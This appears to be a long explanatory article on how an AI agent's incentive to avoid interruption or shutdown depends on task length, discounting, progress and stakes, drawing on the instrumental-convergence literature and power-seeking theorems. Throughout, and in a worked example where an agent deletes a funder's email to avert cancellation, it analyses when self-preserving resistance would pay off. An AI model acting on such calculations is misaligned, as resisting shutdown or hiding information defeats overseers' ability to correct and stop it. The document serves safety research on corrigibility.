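# How incentives to avoid interruption grow with task horizon and invested progress

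## What is the claim that longer tasks make AI agents avoid interruption?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps and with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to find out why a certain battery material degrades and write a report, a task that should take four weeks. After three weeks, the agent has read the literature, run several hundred simulations and dropped two hypotheses. Then its supervisor tells it to stop. Researchers have argued since 2008 that such an agent has a reason to avoid stopping, because it cannot reach its goal while it is off. A natural further claim is that this reason is stronger for longer tasks and grows as the agent completes more of the work.

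An interruption is any outside event that stops the agent's work on the task. How much the agent loses depends on whether the interruption is a pause, after which the same task resumes, or a cancellation, which ends the task for good. If the supervisor needs the computers over the weekend and restarts the agent on Monday with its files intact, the agent loses two days. If the laboratory drops the project permanently, so that neither this agent nor a successor ever writes the report, the agent loses the whole result. A handover to another agent counts as a pause because the work goes on, even if the first agent never runs again.

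The three weeks of work also involve two kinds of progress. Sunk progress is past effort, such as the computing time already used, which is gone whether the agent stops or carries on. Progress at risk is completed work that an interruption would destroy or make useless. The simulation results, for example, are still useful to whoever finishes the report, so they could be lost in this way. The weekend pause puts almost none of the work at risk, while the cancellation may put all of it at risk. A pause can also destroy progress. If a crash wipes the agent's files and the supervisor restarts it from the beginning, the interruption is only a pause, but three weeks of results are lost.

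### The vocabulary

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores called rewards. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run. If the research agent receives its reward only when it delivers the report, that is a completion reward. A program that scores a point for every game of chess it plays receives a stream reward, which keeps arriving for as long as the program operates.

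An agent's goal is what its choices aim at, and it can differ from the reward used to train the agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys became a goal alongside opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. A calculation about reward therefore applies to a trained agent only to the extent that the agent's goal resembles that reward. The stakes also depend on the agent's goal, because they are how much better success is than failure, measured by that goal.

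An agent's horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes when making a choice. This is different from how long its task lasts. A thermostat can run for thirty years while responding only to the current temperature, and an agent could in principle work for four weeks while considering only the next few minutes in each choice.

An agent may still give later rewards within its horizon less weight than earlier ones. The usual way to model this is with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward *r* that arrives *t* steps from now therefore counts as γ<sup>*t*</sup>*r* today. If each step is a day and the report is seven days away, it counts for about 48% of its full value with γ = 0.9 and about 93% with γ = 0.99. Patience is the willingness to give up value now for more value later, so a discount factor near 1 means high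 patience. Horizon and patience are related but distinct. An agent whose concern ends with tonight's episode gives tomorrow no weight, even if its γ is exactly 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no cut-off still gives a reward thirty days away about 4% of its value.

### The argument from chess robots to final goals

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the basic argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a robot that plays chess (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). Nobody has told the robot to protect itself, but it can't play any more games once someone turns it off. Any action that lets this happen therefore scores very low by the robot's own measure, and Omohundro concluded that the robot would act strongly to prevent it. He restated the argument more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he allowed exceptions for what he calls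 perverse goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument more carefully. Suppose an agent has a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, that extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make success more likely if it is still around later to act. This gives it an instrumental reason to stay around, as a means to achieving its goal.

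People mostly value survival for its own sake, but designers could build an agent that does not. Bostrom argued that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, such an agent would still care to some degree about surviving, because surviving would help it achieve its goals. The laboratory's agent could be indifferent to whether it exists next month and still have a reason to exist until its report is due next week.

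Bostrom generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate aims would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro called these aims "drives", but Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. For example, most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but this wouldn't normally be called a drive.

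One of Bostrom's qualifications is that software can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so the survival of one running program may matter little to its goal as long as something keeps pursuing that goal. If a successor with the same aim will finish the battery report just as well, the first agent has much less reason to keep itself running.

Both versions of the argument conclude that an agent has a reason to avoid interruption, but neither establishes how strong that reason is. Omohundro assigns a low score to being off without calculating it, so his argument applies equally to a robot with one game left to play and a robot with a million. Bostrom's "to some degree" is more guarded, and time enters his version only through the condition that the goal extends into the future. Later authors proved theorems along similar lines. The claim that the reason grows with anything, such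 as task length, is an additional claim about its size.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Resistance here means action an agent takes to prevent, delay or undo an interruption against its overseers' wishes. Nothing so far implies that the agent in the laboratory will do this. An agent that asks for another week, and stops when the supervisor says no, has acted on its reason to continue without resisting.

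Thorstad, a philosopher critical of the standard argument, finds a gap at this point in Bostrom's thesis, which he splits into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent that wants to finish its report may also want to follow its supervisor's instructions, and following them may always outweigh finishing the report. Thorstad also notes, but leaves aside, that many of these arguments assume an agent is well described as having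 goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious.

Even an agent with a single goal and a reason to avoid interruption will resist only if it notices that someone may stop it, has some means of interfering, and stands to gain enough to justify the drawbacks and the risk of failure. A stronger reason to avoid interruption might therefore lead to more resistance, or it might make no visible difference.

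There is also a case for expecting the gap to close in practice. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a recent restatement of the argument for engineers, Chin (2026) attributes resistance to persistence. An agent must keep going past obstacles to be useful on a long project, but the same ability makes it resist interruption if it treats an order to stop as another obstacle. On this account, an agent with no wish to live could still resist because it fails to tell a supervisor's decision from a broken simulation. This makes long projects the natural place to look for resistance, but it leaves open whether an agent with a month of work ahead is more prone to the mistake than one with an hour.

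### Four claims in one

The idea that longer tasks make agents avoid interruption bundles together several things that tend to arrive at the same time. A longer task usually puts the outcome further off. By the time anyone interrupts, more work may lie behind the agent, and laboratories are likely to spend a month of computing on questions that matter more than those they give an hour. Pulled apart, the idea becomes four claims about the strength of an agent's reason to avoid interruption, each of which changes one thing and holds the others fixed:

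1. Horizon: the reason is stronger in an agent whose choices take more distant outcomes into account.
2. Patience: the reason is stronger in an agent whose discount factor is closer to 1.
3. Progress: the reason is stronger when the agent has already done more of the task.
4. Stakes: the reason is stronger when the agent's goal ranks success further above failure.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If only the stakes claim holds, an agent would sacrifice more to keep working on a more valuable report, but would treat day two and day twenty-one alike. Another agent might try to keep working on a nearly finished job but abandon a barely started one, regardless of what either was worth. Each claim can also be true of cancellations but not pauses, or of an agent's reasons to avoid interruption but not its actual resistance.

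Because the four claims are separate, finding that agents resist interruption more often on four-week tasks than on one-hour tasks would not by itself favor any one claim over the others. Comparing the same agent early and late in one task does not fully solve the problem, because by day twenty-one it has done more work and also has less left to do. Whether training on long tasks gives agents long horizons is a separate empirical question.

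### How long the tasks now are

The question has become practical because agents now work on tasks long enough for someone to interrupt. A supervisor seldom needs to stop a two-minute job, but during a week of work, priorities shift, budgets run out and people discover mistakes. The standard measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave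 a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra's 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

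If the doubling continued at the same pace, tasks that take four working weeks would come within reach about seven months after tasks that take one. The battery project might still take longer, because research requires judgement, where the models are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

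METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, usually in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. This measures the difficulty of the task, not how far ahead an agent looks when making choices or how long it works, which is typically several times less than the human's time. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If an agent is stopped after six hundred of those problems, the six hundred answers remain. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

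## How do task length, patience and stakes change the cost of an interruption?

A small model lets us vary task length, patience and stakes one at a time to see how each affects an agent's reason to avoid interruption. This illustrative model assumes that the agent assigns a number to every outcome, estimates the odds correctly and picks the option with the highest expected total, though real agents may not work this way.

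### When resisting pays

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described an agent with a shutdown button that someone else may press. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the choice. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. If the agent interferes, the probability falls to *f*. Thornley proved, under six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans, that an agent which prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably interfere. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button, so interfering costs it nothing. Once there is a cost, the agent resists only when

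(*g* − *f*) × *L* > *C*

where *L* is what it loses if someone interrupts it and *C* is the cost of resisting, both measured by the agent's own goal.

For example, suppose the laboratory's agent values the finished battery report at 100 points. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its supervisor will cancel the project, and it could lower this to 30% by deleting an email in which the project's funder asks to withdraw. Deleting the email is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 points. The agent deletes the email if it assigns the deletion a penalty of 20 points, but not if the penalty is 60.

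The loss is the difference in value between finishing the report and whatever would happen instead. If the agent would move on to another project that it values at 70 points, it loses only 30 points from cancellation. Deleting the email is then worth 15 points, which is less than even the lower cost. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the value of the best compliant option as one of four factors that decide whether an AI "goes rogue". The others are how much it values the prize, how much it dislikes the means, and how bad a failed attempt would be.

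*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) combines some of these factors in a formula for the net gain from resisting rather than complying. The gain is the chance of success times what success recovers, minus the loss from making the attempt, minus the chance of provoking a new intervention times the extra loss it brings. Suppose a different attempt has a 50% chance of removing the whole 80% risk to the report, which would recover 80 points. The attempt uses up 5 points and carries a 25% chance that the supervisor notices and ends the agent's other projects too, an extra loss of 160 points. On average, the agent gains 40 points from success, loses 5 from making the attempt and loses 40 from being caught, so resisting leaves it 5 points worse off than complying.

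*Human Control* (2023) allows for cases in which a human's command shuts the system down immediately, whatever the system decides. In those cases *g* − *f* is zero, so the system has no reason to resist, however high the stakes.

An interruption can also benefit the agent. Clark notes that an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes may do better with interruptions than without them, even if it is certain what its goal is. Thorstad adds that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a correct report is worth 100 points and a badly wrong one is worth −300. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its report is badly wrong, finishing is worth 80 points. If the supervisor's order to stop raises that chance to 30%, finishing is worth −20, and the agent should prefer to stop.

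### What a cancellation costs at the start of a task

Now suppose the agent expects cancellation to be a real loss. The comparisons here look at tasks of different lengths at the moment they begin, to separate the effect of length from the effect of progress. They cover only cancellations, since a pause delays a reward without removing it and usually causes a much smaller loss.

With a completion reward *R* that arrives *n* steps from now, cancellation costs the agent

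*R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>

If success is uncertain, the loss is smaller. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a proof that a reward of 1 for success, paid only at a fixed final step *H*, is worth γ<sup>*H*</sup> times the probability of success. If each step is a day, γ is 0.99 and the agent has an 80% chance of finishing its 100-point report in 28 days, it would lose about 60 points from cancellation on the first morning.

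In this formula, an agent loses less when a longer task is cancelled, because the reward is further away. If γ is 1, length makes no difference. Neither result supports the idea that longer tasks give agents a stronger reason to avoid cancellation.

Stream rewards behave differently. If the agent receives *r* at each of *m* remaining steps, starting now, cancellation costs it

*r*(1 − γ<sup>*m*</sup>)/(1 − γ)

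or simply *rm* when γ is 1. Each additional step adds something to the loss, although later steps add less and less. The table compares a single reward of 100 points at the end of a task with a stream of 1 point per step.

| Steps in the task | Completion reward, γ = 0.99 | Completion reward, γ = 0.999 | Stream reward, γ = 0.99 | Stream reward, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
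| 100 | 36.6 | 90.5 | 63.4 | 95.2 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 99.3 | 393.6 |

For an agent that could run forever, the stream is worth 10*r* with γ = 0.9, 100*r* with γ = 0.99 and 1,000*r* with γ = 0.999. These are the upper limits for a task of any length. At γ = 0.9, a 100-step task is already worth almost as much as an endless one, so making it longer adds almost nothing, whereas at γ = 0.999 it can still add a great deal.

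A long task can also prolong an agent's reason to avoid interruption without strengthening it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, but survival is useful only until the coffee arrives. A robot with a month-long errand has a reason to survive for a month, but at any given moment that reason may be no stronger than the coffee robot's.

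The stream formula also assumes that running is better than being off, which counts as zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains a proof that certain idealised agents avoid a zero-reward "death" state if their rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. This matters when designers penalise an agent for time to make it work faster. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for the report but loses 1 point for each day of work, with no discounting. If the project is cancelled at the start, the agent loses 72 points if it would have taken 28 days, but is 50 points better off if it would have taken 150.

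### What a given level of patience means

A more patient agent, one with a higher γ, always loses more when an interruption cancels a future completion reward or a positive stream of rewards. If the 28-day report is certain to succeed, the loss is 5 points at γ = 0.9 and 75 points at γ = 0.99. Task length stops mattering only when an agent is very patient. The bound in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* implies that keeping the effect of discounting below 5% over 100 steps requires a γ of about 0.9995.

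However, more patience can weaken the reason to carry on if there are losses ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example with two options. One gives 10 points immediately. The other gives nothing at first, then 50 points, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If the first option is to accept a stop and the second is to carry on, a moderately patient agent carries on, but a very patient one accepts the stop because it gives the later loss almost full weight.

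A discount factor is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps. That is more than two months if each step is a day, but under twelve minutes if each step is a ten-second action.

The discount factor used to train an agent may also differ from the trained agent's patience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two uses of the discount factor. Economists treat it as part of a person's preferences, describing how willing they are to trade present for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, it also keeps endless totals finite and makes the calculations converge, so programmers often tune it. The formulas need the discount factor that describes the agent's preferences, which nobody can simply read off the training code.

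### One-off threats and standing risks

So far the agent has faced a one-off threat: a single interruption that is about to happen. Long projects often carry a standing risk instead. Suppose the funder reviews the battery project at every step, and each review has a probability *h* of ending it. The project survives *n* reviews with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Under review, the report is therefore worth *R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> at the start, and without reviews it is worth *R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>. The difference is what the agent would gain by getting rid of the reviews:

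*R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>[1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The intuition about long tasks is partly right. A 1% risk of interruption at each step is unlikely to end a ten-step project but will probably end a hundred-step one. With γ = 1, removing that risk is worth about 10% of *R* for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

More steps mean more reviews to survive, but with any discounting they also lower the reward's present value by delaying it, so there is less to protect. The table gives the value of removing a 1% standing risk as a share of *R*.

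| Steps in the task | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 69 | 50% | 47% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 23% |
| 239 | 91% | 72% | 8% |
| 500 | 99% | 60% | 0.7% |

The value of removing a standing risk peaks at a task length of 9 steps when γ = 0.9, 69 steps when γ = 0.99, and 239 steps when γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9 the peak is only about 3% of *R*, and at γ = 0.99 the value falls almost to nothing after the peak. So a longer task strengthens the reason to remove the risk up to a length that depends on the agent's patience, and then weakens it.

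A stream reward has no such peak. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, removing the risk is worth about 0.4*r* for a 10-step task, 20*r* for 100 steps and 49*r* for 500. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) works out the case of a task that never ends. The agent can comply and face a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step, or accept a one-time cost to make itself safe forever. A 1% chance of shutdown acts like extra discounting, lowering the agent's effective γ from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. Complying is then worth 50.25*r*, compared with 100*r* without the risk. Resisting also uses up one step's reward, so it is better than complying if its cost is below 48.75*r*.

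In Saklakov's second example, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the agent would accept a penalty of at most 3.74*r* to resist. But this example changes both patience and risk from the first. If the risk stays at 1% and only γ falls to 0.9, the threshold drops slightly below zero. The agent would then not resist even without a penalty, because the step it gives up is worth more than the safety it gains. In this model, when the risk is 1%, resisting without a penalty is worthwhile only for agents with γ above about 0.91.

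The figures also depend heavily on Saklakov's assumption that resistance always works. If the more patient agent's attempt succeeds only half the time, and failure means immediate shutdown, resisting is worth half of 99*r*, or 49.5*r*, before any penalty for resisting. Complying is worth more, at 50.25*r*. An agent with a long and valuable future under supervision risks losing that future if its attempt fails.

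### Why stakes matter only relative to something else

Doubling *R* doubles the loss in every formula for a completion reward, and doubling *r* does the same for a stream. Higher stakes therefore seem to give an agent a stronger reason to resist interruption. Experiments would have to show whether agents respond this way, but even in theory it depends on how much the agent would lose by resisting as the stakes rise.

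Suppose the agent subtracts a fixed *C* = 60 points for disobeying, and resisting would lower the chance of cancellation by *g* − *f* = 50 percentage points. Without discounting, the agent resists once the report is worth more than 60/0.5 = 120 points. Discounting raises the threshold to *C*/[(*g* − *f*)γ<sup>*n*</sup>], which is 328 points for a task of *n* = 100 steps at γ = 0.99. So for a one-off threat like this, the longer the task, the more the report must be worth before the agent resists.

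Raising the stakes doesn't change an agent's choices if the penalty for disobedience grows in proportion to the value of the report. An agent that values the report at 1,000 points and penalizes disobedience by 600 makes the same choices as one that uses 100 and 60. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes the general result that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. "High stakes" must therefore mean that success matters a lot compared with something else the agent values.

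The same lemma also applies to adding a constant to every reward, but that part fails when an agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose an agent gets −1 per step while running and 0 once it is off, so it would rather stop. Adding 2 points to each running step, while leaving the reward for being off at 0, makes the agent prefer to continue.

These thresholds suggest making the penalty for resisting, or the bonus for obeying, larger than anything a task could offer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* why a fixed amount may not be enough. The bonus works only if it exceeds the largest possible difference in task value, and an agent with several tasks adds their values together, so the bonus must grow with the number of tasks. If each task can be worth up to 40 points, a bonus of 150 outweighs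 three tasks but not four. Length does matter here, because a longer assignment can contain more separate things worth finishing.

Patience creates a similar difficulty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent to accept correction by scoring five goals separately, giving deference to humans the most weight and task reward the least. Large enough gaps between the weights guarantee that the agent defers in a single decision. For a series of decisions, the theorem requires safety margins larger than a quantity proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This ratio is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Nayebi proposes, as future work, widening the gaps as γ approaches 1. In the current theorem, however, the quantity that the margins must exceed also grows with the weights, so larger weights don't solve the problem, and the conditions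 can hold only when γ is below about 0.09. A more patient agent of this design might still defer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Making the bonus for obedience infinite does not work either. Benavoli and colleagues point out that every obedient option would then have infinite value, so the agent could no longer tell a good report from a bad one. They propose that the agent first compare options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No report is then valuable enough, and no list of tasks long enough, to justify resisting a clear order, but the agent can still do good work the rest of the time.

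They recommend building this ordering into the agent because it is hard to learn from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out whether the human wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever answer was more common. So if most examples favour staying on, it learns to prefer that even after someone tells it to stop.

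## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about farsighted agents?

The loss formulas need a known goal, such as a battery report worth 100 points, but nobody can simply read a trained agent's goal off its code. Some researchers therefore describe what the agent can do, leave its goal open, and work out how many possible goals would make shutdown a bad choice. Most of the resulting "power-seeking theorems" build on results that Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021).

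### States, policies and POWER

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and finitely many actions. The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the theorems, a reward function stands for the agent's goal. It gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there.

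The theorems model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so they cover cancellations but not pauses. Like any other state, it has its own reward, which the agent goes on collecting forever. The formula for stream rewards treated being off as worth zero, but here some goals favour shutdown because they give the off state a high reward.

A policy determines how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, which weights a visit *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves into a room at the next step and stays there makes 1 discounted visit to its starting state and 9 to the room. If the starting state has a reward of 0.2 and the room 0.8, this policy has a value of 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4. An agent has more options in a state when it can produce more visit distributions from there.

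The paper treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it with a quantity called POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent gets from state *s* under the best policy, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s*, and the average is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

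Suppose each state has an independent random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. Neither value depends on γ. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but must come straight back. Its POWER falls from about 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

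Greater patience therefore doesn't generally raise POWER. It raises the total reward at stake, as in the formula for stream rewards, but POWER is scaled to remove that growth.

### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking a reward function and reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way. Three states with rewards of 0, 1 and 5 give six versions. Most goals favour one set of options over another if, in every family of this kind, at least as many versions favour the first set as favour the second. The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If one action gives the agent a copy of everything another action offers, plus something extra, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any goal that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set. At least as many versions in each family therefore favour the larger set as favour the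 smaller one.

Suppose an agent can either shut down at the next step or enter a corridor that leads to *k* rooms, where it must choose one and stay permanently. Every state again has a random reward between 0 and 1. If γ is very close to 1, the one step in the corridor hardly matters, so the agent heads for the permanent state with the highest reward. Shutdown is one of *k* + 1 permanent states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so it is the best choice for 1/(*k* + 1) of the reward functions. That is 25% with three rooms, 10% with nine and 1% with ninety-nine. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about Pac-Man. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run patterns open, so most reward functions favour staying alive even if they don't resemble the game's score.

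Some later descriptions of the result make a stronger claim than "most" reward functions. Saklakov, for example, cites Turner and colleagues as proving that the best policy avoids shutdown "almost surely" for almost all reward functions. But in the case with three rooms, a quarter of the goals still favour shutdown.

### Where patience matters

In the corridor example, shutdown is the best choice when its reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the best room's. The share of goals that favour it works out as

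1/2 − γ[*k*/(*k* + 1) − 1/2]

| γ | Goals favouring shutdown, 3 rooms | Goals favouring shutdown, 9 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 10.4% |
| approaching 1 | 25% | 10% |

An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, so it compares the off state with the corridor and ignores the rooms. As γ rises, the agent gives the rooms more weight, and more of its possible goals favour staying on. Most of this increase happens well before γ reaches 0.99.

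The agent's patience has no effect if the rooms open directly off the starting state. Each room then takes as long to reach as shutdown, and shutdown is best for 1/(*k* + 1) of the goals at any γ.

A different layout reverses the effect. Suppose the agent can either shut down or start a project in one of nine ways, all of which lead to the same permanent ending. An agent with γ = 0 compares the off state with nine next steps, so only 10% of goals favour shutdown. As γ approaches 1, it compares the off state with one ending, and the share rises to 50%. Patience therefore makes more random goals favour avoiding shutdown only when staying on keeps enough different long-run outcomes open.

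The paper's own results fall into groups according to the discount factor they require:

| Result | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| A state that offers a copy of another state's useful options has at least as much POWER for most goals | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Under further conditions, an action that leads to a copy of another action's options is best for at least as many goals | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
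| A state with access to more long-run patterns has at least as much POWER for most goals | The limit γ = 1 |
| Agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run patterns, and so tend to avoid shutdown | Average reward only |
| Agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others | Conjecture for γ ≈ 1 |

The results that hold for every γ require the two sets of options to match closely, including in how long each takes to reach. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. Their general result about shutdown instead assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. No finite delay changes that average, so only the states the agent keeps returning to matter. The result also concerns only where the agent ends up. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to idle forever in one particular spot, but it may well stop there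 for a while. This is another reason not to apply the theorem to pauses.

Thorstad's simplified version of the argument states the shutdown result for every discount factor, but a small example shows that this is too broad. Suppose an agent can either shut down or pass through three corridor states in a row to reach a choice of two rooms. Each possible goal gives a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in every other. If the off state has the 0, the agent should stay on. If a corridor state has it, shutdown is better because it avoids a step without reward. If any other state has it, the agent does equally well either way. Shutdown is therefore better for three goals and staying on for only one, at every γ below 1, even 0.9999. For an agent that maximises average reward, a single step without reward in the corridor makes no difference, so staying on is better for one goal and shutdown for none.

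These goals are unusual because they make the agent indifferent between several endings. With the random rewards used earlier, exact ties have probability zero, and the shares move smoothly towards their limit. Turner and colleagues prove that an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, because POWER changes continuously with γ. They leave a similar result for the best action to future work.

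The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources is also unproved. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources, to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that wanting to keep options open doesn't imply wanting it enough to take resources from people. The conjecture matters more for arguments about human extinction than for the question of interruption.

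### Goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues count every possible reassignment of rewards, including goals that no sensible training process would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the count to goals that would have made the agent behave as it did in training. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

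Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead elsewhere. The rewards of these new states played no part in training, so swapping them between states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The proof assumes that no reward is negative.

Here the agent receives the off state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it receives that reward at every step. Suppose a goal gives the off state 10 points and a room 1 point per visit, and the agent can reach either at the next step. If both rewards repeat forever, shutdown is better at any γ above 0. If the off state's reward comes only once, the room is worth 1/(1 − γ) points and beats shutdown when γ is above 0.9. Patience matters much more in this version because it raises the value of staying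 on but not the value of shutdown.

The theorem counts states that the agent can reach and then keep revisiting. Krakovna and Kramar add up the discounted visits to such a state, starting from the next step, and require the total to exceed 1. This sets a minimum for γ. If the agent arrives after *d* steps and can then stay forever, the condition is

γ<sup>*d* − 1</sup>/(1 − γ) > 1

Any γ above 0 is enough for a room one step away, but the threshold rises to 0.5 at two steps, about 0.82 at ten, and about 0.97 at a hundred.

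When a state meets the condition, swapping its reward with the off state's turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, the off state must have a higher reward than the room, because the agent could have made more than one discounted visit to the room instead. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best. If *n* states meet the condition, these swaps turn each goal that favours shutdown into *n* different goals that don't. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals compatible with training therefore avoid shutdown.

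With one room at each of the four distances, the guaranteed share is 1/2 at γ = 0.4, 2/3 at γ = 0.6, 3/4 at γ = 0.9 and 4/5 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ also makes an individual agent more patient, because every later reward gains weight relative to the next step, when the shutdown reward comes. A goal that favours staying on at one value of γ therefore also favours it at every higher value. This result depends on the model's assumptions that shutdown is rewarded only once and that no reward is negative.

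### Counts say little about strength

A goal that barely favours staying on counts as much in these results as one that favours it overwhelmingly. Suppose ninety-nine rooms open directly off the starting state, and all rewards lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Shutdown is still best for only 1% of the goals. But with γ = 0.99, no agent could gain more than about 1 point in total by avoiding shutdown, so a 2-point penalty for resisting would make every agent comply. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 instead, the share is the same, but the largest possible gain is about 99 points.

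An action that gives an agent more POWER, meaning more ability to pursue goals in general, isn't necessarily best for most goals either. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between going north, where the agent has a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast, where it has 2/3. Northeast is nevertheless best for two-thirds of random goals. Going north keeps three endings within reach, including the two to the northeast, but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two.

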